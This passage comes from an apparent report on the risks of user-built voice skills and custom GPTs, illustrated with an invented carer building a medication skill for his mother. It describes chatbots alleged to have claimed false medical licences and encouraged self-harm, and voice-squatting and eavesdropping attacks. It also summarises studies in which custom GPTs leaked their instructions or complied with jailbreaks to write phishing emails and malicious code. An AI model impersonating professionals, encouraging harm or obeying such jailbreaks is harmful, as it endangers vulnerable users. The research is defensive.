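Mistakes in sample code on GitHub are hard to correct because later fixes to the original do not reach the copies builders have already made. Liao and colleagues reported the faulty examples to Amazon, but each skill that already contained the code needed its own repair. Of the six builders who replied to the researchers, one had fixed the problem and two planned to. Even within a single tutorial, a correction may not reach every version. One official tutorial had ten versions of a skill that all asked for the same data, but only the tenth had a privacy policy.

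A hosted platform has a better chance, because its owner runs the back end for every skill. If the platform added the five-star request as a standard sentence whenever a skill ran, the owner could remove it from every skill by deleting it once. But if the editor had copied the sentence into each builder's project, deleting it from the template would only help new skills. Guo and colleagues do not report which happened.

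Having the low-code tool correct faults for all builders should work best when the faults are the same in every skill. The tool can reject a one-word invocation name, or refuse to publish a skill that collects data until the builder adds a privacy policy. The right wording for that policy depends on what data each builder collects, so one standard policy won't suit every skill. The tool could instead compare the policy with the skill's slots and permissions, as SkillScanner does, and warn the builder about a mismatch.

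The evidence that templates spread mistakes is stronger than the evidence that correcting templates works. Researchers have traced copied faults through code and found the same forbidden request in thousands of similar skills, but none of these studies measured what happened after a platform corrected a shared template. Correcting templates is still sensible to try, because it is much easier for builders than learning every rule.

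Amazon is stricter with Alexa+. Its *Policy Requirements*, updated in July 2026, require a working privacy policy link and, before an add-on's first use, a prompt that tells users what data they will share. They also bar near-duplicates of add-ons already in the store. This should stop a faulty template from producing hundreds of copies, but it could also keep out many small businesses that want to use the same good template.

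## False, medical and child-unsuitable content

False or unsuitable content can do more harm in speech than on a screen. If Rosa looked up metformin on the web, she would see several results, each with the name of a website, but her speaker gives her one answer and no visible source. Bispham, Sattar and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications*, cite research finding that people trust voice assistants partly because they seem human, and consider them more reliable than a web search. Users also don't always realize they are talking to a third-party skill, so they may think a stranger's health advice comes from Amazon. The listener may also be a child who can't judge the answer, or someone ill who acts on it straight away.

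### False facts

Bispham and colleagues looked for misinformation in voice apps that offer "facts" because these apps seemed likely to contain it and were easy to test. They tried 590 Google actions and 1,022 Alexa skills, choosing the skills at random from 5,796 in the UK store with "facts" in their titles. A chatbot talked to each app and saved a transcript. The researchers read the transcripts for potentially harmful statements that were untrue or were opinions presented as fact.

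They found 17 cases, nine on Google and eight on Alexa, or about one for every hundred apps they tried. The cases vary a lot in how much they matter:

| App | What users heard | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Funny Facts and Freaky Facts (Alexa) | Chickenpox has been eradicated | The disease was smallpox |
| Four calorie apps (Google) | The average Indian meal contains 100 calories | The figure is far too low |
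| Teething Facts (Alexa) | The safest approach is to return any remedy you bought | Official advice does not reject these remedies |
| My Trivia (Alexa) | The most interesting job is in tech | This is an opinion |

A parent who believed the first claim might misjudge a child's rash, but the last claim could hardly hurt anyone. Most of the false statements look like mistakes. Bispham and colleagues suspected deliberate propaganda in only one app, which made a false claim about education in Pakistan. The four calorie apps used almost the same sentence, so their builders may have copied it from one another or from a shared source.

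Seven of the eight Alexa cases came from skills that Alexa opened when the researchers had asked for different ones, so a listener who chooses a skill carefully may still hear a carelessly made one. The eight cases therefore don't give an error rate for the 1,022 skills in the sample, some of which never opened.

Bispham and colleagues consider 17 a minimum because their chatbot sometimes ended conversations too early, but their definition was broad enough to include a trivia question about jobs. Google's automated fact-checking service recognized none of the 17. The sample covered builders of all kinds, and Google's actions no longer exist, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of error that get into a store than of how common they are now.

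### Health skills

In *VerHealth*, Shezan, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested the 813 skills they found in the health and fitness category of the US Alexa store in May 2019. Amazon required health skills to state in their descriptions that they were no substitute for professional medical advice. Excluding six skills that Amazon had approved to handle medical records, 697 (86%) lacked this disclaimer. The disclaimer goes on the store page, which someone who opens a skill by voice may never see. Its absence breaks Amazon's rule but is little evidence of whether the skill's answers are dangerous.

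To find skills that stored health data, the researchers' software told each one something like "my blood group is B positive" and later asked for the information back. Amazon's rules did not let ordinary skills collect health data, but 244 skills (30%) repeated it, and 86 of those still did so after the software had disabled them. More skills may have stored health data, because a skill can store data without repeating it.

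Some of these skills needed the data to be useful, such as Insulin Calculator, which stored blood glucose levels. If Daniel had published a version of Rosa's Medicines that recorded when she last took a tablet, it would have broken the same rule.

The researchers also put 600 questions about common symptoms to the skills. They collected 562,302 replies, but only 260 different ones, and 170 of those contained no medical advice. One skill answered a question about low back ache by asking the user to pick a day to start. Three medical students rated the other 90:

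| Rating | Replies out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Factually correct | 69 |
| Matched the question | 29 |
| Needed more information from the user first | 48 |
| Incorrect | 12 |
| Incorrect and risky | 3 |

Irrelevant answers were much more common than false ones. When the software asked what to do for skin ulcers, one skill explained what causes them. The 12 incorrect answers accounted for only 51 of 31,725 medical replies, and the three risky ones came up once each. Shezan and colleagues warn that a wrong answer could reach many people if many skills share it, but the widely shared answers in their data were mostly correct. Real users may ask different questions, and the panel had only three students.

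A gap in an interaction model can also matter more in a health skill than in a quiz, where a misunderstood answer would lose the player a point. Shezan and colleagues examined the code of five open-source health skills and found that one, DepressionAI, treated "not ok" as a positive feeling because its builder had not included enough phrases.

### Medical agents built from written instructions

A person could make a custom GPT by writing a paragraph of instructions, and could call it a doctor. Chu, Modi and colleagues found 1,055 health-related GPTs in OpenAI's store in September 2024 (*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, 2025). Of these, 624 used a title such as "doctor", "nurse" or "therapist" in their name or description. None appeared on the US, European or Australian lists of approved medical devices, although a GPT that only provides general information may not need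 approval.

Most of these GPTs had few users. One, called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", accounted for over 200,000 of the roughly 360,000 conversations. Chu and colleagues asked the ten most popular GPTs what research supported their safety. Two refused to discuss it, and the other eight named no specific evidence. This is a weak test, because a GPT may have no information about its own evaluation. By November 2026, seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

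Chu and colleagues studied names and descriptions, while Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, also tested medical answers. In January 2026 they collected details of 6,233 medical GPTs, then tested the 1,000 most used and 500 less popular ones. They asked each GPT a diagnostic question five times, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

The average score was 0.92, but about a quarter of the GPTs scored 0.8 or less. The score also covered completeness and the quality of citations, so a low score did not necessarily mean a false diagnosis. Five GPTs scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, which may have been the safest response. The high average is probably due more to OpenAI's language models than to the builders' instructions.

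Users could not rely on popularity to find accurate GPTs. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03), and reviews were no better a guide. Over 90% of the 6,233 GPTs had no ratings.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also report that 49.8% of the GPTs they tested broke OpenAI's usage policies. They used a language model to classify each GPT from its name, description and suggested opening questions, and human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of its classifications. The figure therefore reflects how builders presented their GPTs, not how often the GPTs gave harmful advice. A GPT called "Instant Diagnosis AI" might give more careful answers than one with a modest name.

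One author had published 690 of these GPTs. Of the 170 that could send data to outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that users could open.

### When a correct answer goes out of date

Ogundoyin and colleagues count outdated statements as a type of false medical information. An answer about one person's treatment can become outdated overnight, as in this invented example:

1. **January.** Rosa takes two metformin tablets a day. Daniel types "One with breakfast and one with your evening meal", checks it against the label and tests the skill. The answer is correct.
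2. **April.** A blood test shows that Rosa's kidneys are working less well, so the drug could build up in her body. Her doctor tells her to stop the evening tablet. Daniel is away, and nobody updates the skill.
3. **That evening.** Rosa can't remember exactly what the doctor told her, so she asks the speaker. It tells her to take one with her evening meal, and she does.

Alexa recognized Rosa's words correctly, chose the right skill and matched the right intent, but the answer has been wrong for her since April. The skill would still pass if Daniel repeated his January test, because he would be comparing its answer with his own old list. A fact-checker might not object either, since two tablets a day is an ordinary dose and is wrong only for Rosa.

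How long the danger lasts depends on how often Daniel checks the skill against her prescription. If he checks every 30 days and the dose changes at a random point between checks, the skill will keep giving the old answer for 15 days on average. At one unwanted tablet each evening, that means about 15 extra tablets. Weekly checks would cut the average to three or four tablets.

Daniel could also include a date in the answer: "On 10 January, your dose was one with breakfast and one with your evening meal." Even a question-and-answer template allows this, but Rosa would have to notice that the date is old. In a visual editor, he could add a condition so that, after her next medication review, the skill tells her to ring the pharmacy instead of reading out doses. If Daniel then forgot to update the skill, she would hear no dose, which is safer than hearing a wrong one. The condition would not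 help if her dose changed before the review, so he would still need to hear about every new prescription.

An instructed agent needs the same upkeep. If Daniel uploads a new medication list and forgets to delete the old one, the agent could answer with either dose. The printed list beside Rosa's speaker needs replacing too.

### Children's skills

In *SkillBot*, Le, Huang and colleagues (2021) looked for unsuitable content in 3,434 skills from the Kids category of the US Alexa store. Their software talked to each skill repeatedly, varying its answers to reach different parts of it. Filters flagged 33 skills for possible bad language, and four researchers reviewed these and judged eight unsuitable, including one that insulted the user's looks and another that offered a fact about pigs' orgasms.

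Another 20 skills asked for personal information. Fifteen asked for the user's name, three for their age and two for their birthday. None used Alexa's permission system, which would have required approval in the Alexa app. Altogether, 28 skills (about 0.8% of the sample) had one problem or the other. Two of the problems appeared only eleven steps into a conversation, where a parent trying out the skill would be unlikely to find them.

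Le and colleagues showed sample conversations to 232 American parents who had an Echo speaker. About 43% were uncomfortable with the offensive ones, 12% with those that asked for personal information and 6% with harmless ones. The researchers suspect that parents don't realize a third party receives what a child says. Some parents may also not mind a quiz asking for a first name.

The study doesn't show who built the 28 skills. Le and colleagues suggest that some of the builders may have been inexperienced and unaware of the risks. That seems likely for those who asked for a name to sound friendly, but it is a less convincing explanation for the insults.

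A child can also reach unsuitable content through a well-made skill's opening phrase. Le and colleagues found 581 phrases that were shared by a children's skill and an ordinary one. "Start human body quiz", for example, belonged to both a children's skill and a game marked as having mature content. When they tried the 581 phrases, Alexa opened an ordinary skill that shared the phrase in 157 cases, a children's skill in only 57, and something unrelated in the other 367. Parental controls would have blocked ordinary skills by default, but only about 22% of the parents they asked said they used them.

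### User-made characters

On Character.AI, a companion platform, people chat with characters that other users have made. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a builder needs to supply only a name and a greeting, and the character is public unless the builder changes the setting. The platform filters out slurs and some other words, but the researchers still found a character described as a paedophile and reported it.

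A very short description can be enough to make a character pose convincingly as a professional. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns a character called Emilie, whose description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users. The state alleges that when an investigator described feeling sad and empty, Emilie offered to assess whether medication could help, claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number.

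The language model may well have invented the false licence number without prompting from the character's builder. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that characters on five other platforms also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist asked. So a builder who only wanted a doctor for a story could end up publishing a character that gives false information about its qualifications to someone who is ill.

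The most serious allegations concern children. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit alleging that Character.AI characters drew a boy into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death by suicide. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Kentucky has also sued, alleging that characters encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in 2025 conversations, some of them with children. These claims come from lawsuits and are not court findings.

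In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers simulated nine vulnerable users in 25 scenarios on Character.AI and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. The rate for ordinary conversations is probably lower. Harm was most common when the software responded to a dangerous plan or belief with support and agreement, rather than with hostility. A word filter would often miss such replies, because a sentence like "I understand, and I'm here for you" contains no words to block.

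Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, as *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) notes. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, points out that it is easy to sign up with a false age. In October 2026, after the company had added further safety measures, Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour described in the Kentucky lawsuit.

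The restrictions may also depend on who owns the platform. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, the Illinois Attorney General and 39 others warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, with a court hearing due on 7 and 8 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, or their data, to the buyer. The accounts of children who claimed to be adults will presumably be transferred unless the company has identified them as minors.

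### The case for user-built agents

People still have good reasons to build health or teaching agents despite these problems. Jadczyk (2021) describes how health services have used voice chatbots to sort urgent cases, monitor patients at home and help manage long-term illness. The overview covers professional systems, not ones built by carers, but the needs are similar. Someone with poor eyesight may find it easier to ask a speaker about a medicine than to read a leaflet, and Daniel can include details about his mother that no general health service has.

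Chu and colleagues also expect that some of the health GPTs they found will be useful. One of the most popular draws its answers from the library of AMBOSS, a medical reference service, so its content does not depend on what an amateur typed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI as a place where young people find emotional relief, have fun and work out who they are. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) found that parents and experts judged conversations by the child's age and maturity, the character and what happened in the chat. Its researchers argue that blanket bans and word filters can block suitable or even helpful material. They suggest labels that tell families how a character is likely to behave.

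The evidence that user-built agents help people is much weaker than the arguments that they do. These studies show what people look for in such agents and how accurate some answers are, but they do not show whether patients became healthier or pupils learned more. For example, the educators who liked the SPADE design method were judging it as a way to build assistants and were not assessing their pupils' progress.

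For now, the best candidates are agents whose content rarely changes and whose mistakes the builder is likely to notice. A teacher who makes a vocabulary quiz for her own class will probably hear about a wrong answer at the next lesson. Daniel could apply this test to each part of Rosa's Medicines. Metformin's purpose will stay the same for years, so the skill can explain it. Rosa's dose may change at any appointment, so he should leave it out unless he can keep it up to date.

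## Impersonation, eavesdropping and other deliberate misuse

If Rosa's Medicines reads out an old dose, Daniel has made a mistake. Other builders may set out to deceive people. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019), in *Dangerous Skills*, described two ways to do this, which they called voice squatting and voice masquerading. Suppose a real pharmacy has a skill called "Mill Road Pharmacy", which Rosa uses to order repeat prescriptions:

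- **Voice squatting.** Someone publishes a skill called "Mill Rode Pharmacy" or "Mill Road Pharmacy please". Rosa asks for the real skill, and Alexa opens the other one.
- **Voice masquerading.** Rosa is playing a quiz and says "Open Mill Road Pharmacy." The quiz stays open, greets her as the pharmacy and asks for her date of birth. It could also say "Goodbye" and go on listening.

Squatting depends on how Alexa chooses a skill, while masquerading depends on what a skill does once it is running. A malicious skill can do both. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a review of security research, uses the terms the same way. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues independently discovered the sound-alike version of squatting, which they called skill squatting.

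### Why speech makes impersonation easier

"Mill Road" and "Mill Rode" look different on a screen but sound the same. A phone also shows which app is open, whereas a smart speaker gives few clues. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the light on an Echo shows the device's state but not which skill is talking.

Until April 2017, according to Kumar and colleagues, Alexa users had to enable each skill before using it, which gave them a reason to look at its store page. Alexa now enables many skills automatically when someone asks for them. *SkillFence* (2022) links this change to the risk of confusion, because a misheard name can immediately start a stranger's skill.

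Fraudsters have long registered misspelled versions of popular web addresses to catch people who mistype them. A voice squatter can exploit speech recognition errors instead, so Rosa could say the right name clearly and still reach the wrong skill.

### How often Alexa opened the wrong skill

Kumar and colleagues began by looking for words that Alexa regularly gets wrong. They used recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers and played each one to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of them correctly. Most errors were too varied to be useful to an attacker, but Alexa got 24 of the words wrong more than half the time, usually replacing each with the same wrong word, such as "call" for "coal".

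The researchers then tested whether such errors could send people to the wrong skill. They used half of the speakers to find 27 suitable words, built a pair of test skills for each (such as "Coal" and "Call"), and played Alexa recordings of the other half asking for the first skill. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, more than half the time for 18, and every time for three. The attack never worked for "Loud", because Alexa heard "louder" and turned up the volume.

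Some errors affected one group of speakers much more than others. Alexa opened "Feed" instead of "Fade" in 59% of attempts by speakers from the Mid-Atlantic states, compared with 15% overall. A squatter could use such a name to target people from one region, and a reviewer from elsewhere might miss the problem when testing it.

Kumar and colleagues ran these tests privately and never published the skills. Their test names were also mostly single words, while many real names are longer. Zhang and colleagues tested the full names of 100 published skills on each platform. When people read the names aloud, Alexa consistently misrecognized an average of 45 names per speaker, and Google Assistant misrecognized six. If nobody has registered the misheard name, the assistant can usually still find the right skill. But when the researchers gave some of the misheard names to test skills, more than half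 of those skills opened every time in place of the real ones.

Squatters don't need a speech-recognition error if they can predict what people will add to a name. Alexa looked for the longest skill name that matched the request, so "open sleep sounds please" would open a skill called "sleep sounds please" if there was one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten target skills on each platform:

| Word added to the target's name | Attack skills that Alexa opened | Attack skills that Google opened |
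|---|---|---|
| "please" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "the" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "my" | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "app" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Google appeared to filter out names with some of these words, but the researchers got past the filter by misspelling them.

In a survey of 156 Echo and Google Home owners, half of the Echo users who gave examples of their own requests included "please" in at least one. About 28% of all the owners surveyed had opened a skill they didn't want.

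### A trial with real users

To see what would happen outside the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues published four skills with names close or identical to that of a popular skill, "sleep sounds". Theirs really did play sleep sounds and did not try to collect personal information. They also published a fifth skill with a name that nobody was likely to say by accident. The results for one of the four and for this comparison skill cover three weeks:

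| | "sleep sounds please" | "incredible fast sleep" (comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 325 | 200 |
| Requests per user that the skill didn't recognize | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Sessions per user that ended before any sound played | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Many users of "sleep sounds please" seem to have wanted the popular skill. They left early more often, and across the imitation skills, over 20% of the unrecognized requests were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. The trial can't show exactly how many people reached the wrong skill, because some may have chosen it deliberately. The paper's introduction also reports 2,699 users in a month, but its detailed results give about 1,070.

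The same trial showed how often a dishonest skill could have masqueraded. Across 9,582 requests, users tried to open a different skill 52 times and tried to stop 485 times. Some users cursed Alexa when it would not switch. The researchers' skills did not exploit any of these requests.

A malicious skill could exploit a user's request to stop, because Alexa passed "stop" to the running skill and relied on the skill to close itself, whereas it handled "exit" directly. In the survey, 91% of Alexa users said "stop" to leave a skill and 14% said "exit". A skill could therefore say "Goodbye", stay open in silence and receive a transcript of whatever people said next. The researchers calculated that it could stay open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google, and longer if people kept talking. The speaker's light could reveal that the skill was still open, but 78% of owners judged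 mainly by what they heard.

### What Amazon and Google changed

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to both companies in February 2018. Three months later, Amazon had started detecting silent recordings, which made it harder for a skill to appear closed while still running. Amazon still had no defence against squatting. Google already refused duplicate invocation names and used special sounds and a distinct accent to mark a change of skill. The researchers could imitate those signals with a recording, and the people in their study didn't notice.

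They also built a detector that a platform could run during conversations. It compares a skill's replies with phrases that only the assistant should use, and checks whether a user seems to be addressing the assistant rather than the skill. It caught all 25 simulated attacks. In real conversations from their trial, it flagged 341 apparent attempts to switch away from the skill, of which 326 were genuine. The platform would need to run the detector, because a dishonest builder has no reason to install it.

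Amazon and Google responded to each of several discoveries in 2018, but researchers kept finding new methods, according to *Alexa and Google Home devices leveraged to phish and eavesdrop on users*, a report from Hong Kong's computer emergency centre, HKCERT. In 2019 the security company SRLabs built eight apps, four for each platform, that had ordinary uses, such as reading horoscopes, but could also eavesdrop or ask for passwords. Wccftech's *Stories of Smart Spies* reports that all eight passed review.

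*Smart Spies* (2019) says the attacks were still possible when SRLabs retested them that December, six weeks after making them public. Threatpost (2021) reports that Amazon made some changes in 2019, which researchers called "comically ineffective". Google has since closed its platform, and a 2019 test can't show how well Alexa would resist the same attacks today.

### Were people doing it?

Researchers have looked for signs of squatting in the store, because experiments can show that it works but not that anyone is using it to cheat people. In November 2017, Zhang and colleagues compared the names of 19,670 Alexa skills and found that 4,718 had at least one other skill with an identical, similar-sounding or extended name. Most of these overlaps can be explained without assuming bad intent. For example, 66 skills were called "cat facts", an obvious name for a skill about cats.

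A few names looked more suspicious. One skill was called "me a dog fact", which makes sense only as part of "tell me a dog fact", a request that would otherwise go to the popular "dog fact" skill. Zhang and colleagues also thought that the builders of a scuba quiz and a football skill had deliberately named both skills "space geek", the name of 18 skills about the universe. But the builders could have copied a sample skill and forgotten to change its name.

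Kumar and colleagues found 381 pairs of skills that Alexa might confuse, but no clear evidence that anyone had made them similar on purpose. "Phish Geek" gave facts about the rock band Phish, and "Fish Geek" gave facts about fish. One music fan complained in a review of hearing "Some fish have fangs!" A beginner like Daniel could cause the same problem by choosing a name without checking whether it sounds like another skill's name.

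The largest study, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch and colleagues, 2021), covered 90,194 skills from seven national stores. It found "no substantial abuse of skill squatting in the real world", although some squatting methods worked when the researchers tested them. The study is the best evidence that skill squatting was rare at the time, but it can't rule out a few well-hidden cases because outsiders could not see the code on builders' servers.

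Many skills share an invocation name, which leaves room for confusion. Threatpost reports that the study found only 36,055 of the skills, or 40%, had a name that no other skill used. In the US store, 9,948 skills shared a name with at least one other.

Users could not rely on the publisher's name in the store either. According to NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon's Alexa* (2021), Amazon did not verify the name, so a builder could pose as someone else. The researchers registered skills under some well-known company names, including Ring and Samsung, though Amazon rejected others. A fraudster could then email people a link to a genuine Amazon page with a trusted name on it. The researchers also showed that a builder could change what a skill asked for after Amazon had approved it.

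An Amazon spokesperson told Threatpost that the company reviews skills for security before publishing them and continually monitors live ones. "Any offending skills we identify are blocked during certification or quickly deactivated," the spokesperson said. Both accounts may be accurate, since Amazon can act quickly on the skills it identifies and still miss others.

These studies covered all kinds of builders on the original Alexa. This form of voice squatting should matter less for Alexa+ add-ons, because users don't open them by name. A dishonest builder might instead write a description that leads Alexa+ to choose the wrong add-on.

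### Custom GPTs that reveal their instructions

Someone can attack an instructed agent just by talking to it. A user may be able to get its language model to repeat the builder's instructions, which another builder could then use to make a convincing copy. If Daniel put Rosa's list of medicines in the instructions and shared the GPT with his sister, anyone who got the link might be able to extract the list.

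Wei, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested whether 10,000 custom GPTs would reveal their instructions between July and October 2024. They chose GPTs with many, some and few conversations so that popular ones would not dominate the sample. They found that 98.8% revealed their instructions, and 95.1% did so in response to simple requests. The researchers did not have the original instructions to compare with, but when they checked samples, repeated attempts usually produced almost the same text.

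Telling a GPT to keep its instructions secret did not help much. Of the 2,157 GPTs with such a warning, 77.5% still revealed their instructions in response to simple requests, and only 2.5% revealed nothing useful. Longer warnings with examples of what to refuse worked better but still sometimes failed. It is safest for Daniel to leave anything a stranger must not read out of the instructions.

The researchers also found two pairs of GPTs in the store with identical instructions but different builders. Someone may have copied the instructions, but the study does not show how.

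### Harmful requests and the builder's contribution

Two of the researchers who later studied medical GPTs had already looked at harmful requests. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, collected 14,904 custom GPTs, although the totals for each category show that they tested 4,648. They tried seven kinds of attack on each GPT, then repeated them on eight of OpenAI's own models to see what difference customization made:

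| What the researchers tried to get | Custom GPTs that complied | ChatGPT-4 complied? | OpenAI models that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, through role-play | 96.5% | Yes | 4 of 8 |
| Hidden instructions | 92.9% | No | 0 of 8 |
| A phishing email | 91.2% | No | 0 of 8 |
| A message to trick someone into giving up a password | 80.1% | No | 0 of 8 |
| Malicious code | 69.5% | Yes | 2 of 8 |
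| Sources of pirated software, asked for indirectly | 51.4% | No | 4 of 8 |
| A character that ignores all rules | 6.0% | Yes | 1 of 8 |

The clearest differences are for the phishing emails and the password messages. Most custom GPTs wrote them and none of OpenAI's models did, which suggests that customization weakened the protection. Role-play also worked on ChatGPT-4, so the builders are not solely responsible for that result. In the last row, by contrast, ChatGPT-4 complied but 94% of the custom GPTs did not.

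This comparison is weak, because the study gives a percentage for the custom GPTs but only a pass or a fail for each OpenAI model. A model that complied half the time could have received either mark. The GPTs may also have run on different models from the ones tested. The researchers asked some of the GPTs what they ran on, and those that answered named ChatGPT-4 or ChatGPT-4-turbo, but ChatGPT-4-turbo was not among the eight models tested. Language models are also not very reliable at identifying their own version.

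Differences between types of GPT are better evidence of the builder's influence, since the GPTs probably ran on much the same models. Of the programming GPTs, 88% produced malicious code, compared with only 39% of those for making images. A builder who tells a GPT to be a helpful programmer may unintentionally make it more likely to write whatever code users request. Twenty GPTs in the seven main categories resisted all seven attacks, which Ogundoyin and colleagues attribute to safeguards the GPTs' builders added.

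In all these tests, the user had the bad intentions, and most of the builders had probably done nothing wrong. The percentages therefore don't measure how many GPTs were built for fraud. They also come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, and OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs.

### Where users' words go

A GPT that uses an outside service sends information to that service, and OpenAI does not independently check what the service does with it. Wei and colleagues found 1,568 GPTs with such connections and read the technical descriptions of the data they sent. Of these, 738 (47%) sent users' questions or other parts of the conversation. This is often necessary, because a service can't draw a diagram without a description of it, but a question can contain private details. If Rosa asked such a GPT, "Can I take ibuprofen with my metformin?", the service could receive information about her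 treatment.

The researchers also looked for GPTs that collected personal information they didn't need. A language model flagged 18 of the 1,293 it examined, and manual checks confirmed eight. Six of the eight collected email addresses unnecessarily. One GPT, which made online CVs, asked users to choose a password even though the service created its own, so anyone who entered their usual password would have disclosed it for no reason.

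Eight is probably an underestimate. The researchers used a small language model for the first check, and it could have missed some cases. It is also impossible to tell from a description of the data what the service's owner does with it afterwards. The study doesn't show whether the eight builders were dishonest or just careless.

### What low-code tools add for a dishonest builder

None of these studies measured how much low-code tools help fraudsters. A fraudster who can program could already build everything described here, so the tools mainly reduce the work involved.

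Suppose a squatted name brings in an average of £10 before Amazon removes the skill. That would be too little for a day's programming, but it might be enough for five minutes with a template, and a hundred such names would bring in £1,000. Quick building therefore makes it worth trying names that would each catch only a few people. The thousands of near-copies in the *SkillSim* study show that skills can be produced in such numbers, although they are not evidence of squatting.

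Fraudsters can also abandon accounts more easily when skills take little work to build. If Amazon removes a fraudster's skills, the fraudster can use a template to rebuild them quickly under another name, and weak checks on publishers' names make this easier. The fraudster would still need a new account each time, so stricter checks on who opens an account could slow them down even if building skills took no effort.

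But simple tools limit what a dishonest skill can do. A builder using a question-and-answer template can choose a misleading name and type a false phone number for a bank, but can't record what Rosa says or keep the skill open after it says goodbye, because Amazon runs the back end. A builder using a visual editor with variables and web calls can collect her answers, and one who controls the server can do almost anything the platform allows.

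The owner of a hosted platform can also see every skill on it and shut down a whole group at once. Mass-produced skills share much of their text, so they are easier to find as a group. A careful fraudster who wanted to impersonate one bank convincingly would probably write the code instead of using a template.

Language models weaken some of these limits. A fraudster can use plain language to instruct an agent to hold a persuasive conversation, which no template could do. Malicious agent skills can also hide harmful directions in ordinary text, and a coding agent can write a back end for someone who can't program. Low-code templates are therefore likely to matter most for large numbers of simple deceptions, such as squatted names and false contact details.

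## Review before publication

Skills with squatted names or faulty templates reach strangers only if Amazon certifies them for its store. Certification may be the only time anyone except the builder examines a skill. Reviewers have to catch deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes by builders like Daniel, who has never read the rules.

### What a reviewer can see

To publish Rosa's Medicines, Daniel would write its store page and state on Amazon's privacy and compliance form whether the skill collects personal information, contains advertising or is meant for children under 13. His answers affect what else he must provide, such as a privacy policy. Amazon's testers also have his interaction model and can talk to the skill, but they don't get the back-end code.

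| Material | What a reviewer could learn | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Daniel says the skill collects no personal information | He may not realise that a record of Rosa's tablets counts |
| Store page | The skill answers questions about medicines | The skill may do something else as well |
| Interaction model | Users can name a medicine and a day | The doses are in the back end |
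| Trial conversations | The answer about metformin sounds sensible | Nobody asked about furosemide |

Both people and software test skills before publication. According to Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues found that Amazon's and Google's automated tests interpret a skill's replies as they arrive, and that testing covers only a small part of the possible conversations.

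Testing every route through even a small skill is difficult. A skill that offers three choices at each of five turns has 3⁵, or 243, possible routes. A tester who tries ten of them has about a 4% chance of finding a problem that occurs only at the end of one route. A problem in the greeting is much easier to find, because every route starts there.

### A test with 615 rule-breaking apps

For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) tested certification by submitting 234 skills to Amazon and 381 actions to Google between April 2019 and July 2020. Each app deliberately violated one of 55 content or privacy rules, and five security researchers confirmed the violations.

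Most of the apps were simple so that a tester could easily find the problem. A facts skill gave one reply from a short list and closed. A story skill asked for personal information in its greeting.

| Type of app | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

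Amazon approved 193 of the researchers' 234 skills (82%) on the first submission. Of the 41 it rejected, 38 passed on the second submission and three passed later. The eventual approval rate of 100% therefore shows what a persistent builder could achieve. The first-attempt rate is a better guide to what would happen to someone who broke a rule without knowing it. Google approved 148 actions, or 39%, even though the researchers were just as persistent there.

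Cheng and colleagues attribute 32 of Amazon's 41 rejections to privacy policy violations and nine to user interface problems. Those labels must be loose, because the paper also describes a skill that Amazon first rejected for hate speech, which fits neither category.

The results for individual rules show what reviewers were good at noticing. These figures combine general and children's apps where the researchers submitted both:

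| What the test app did | Approved by Amazon | Approved by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information from children | 7 of 7 | 5 of 25 |
| Gave children unsuitable content | 5 of 5 | 0 of 24 |
| Collected health information | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 |
| Made false or misleading medical claims | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |

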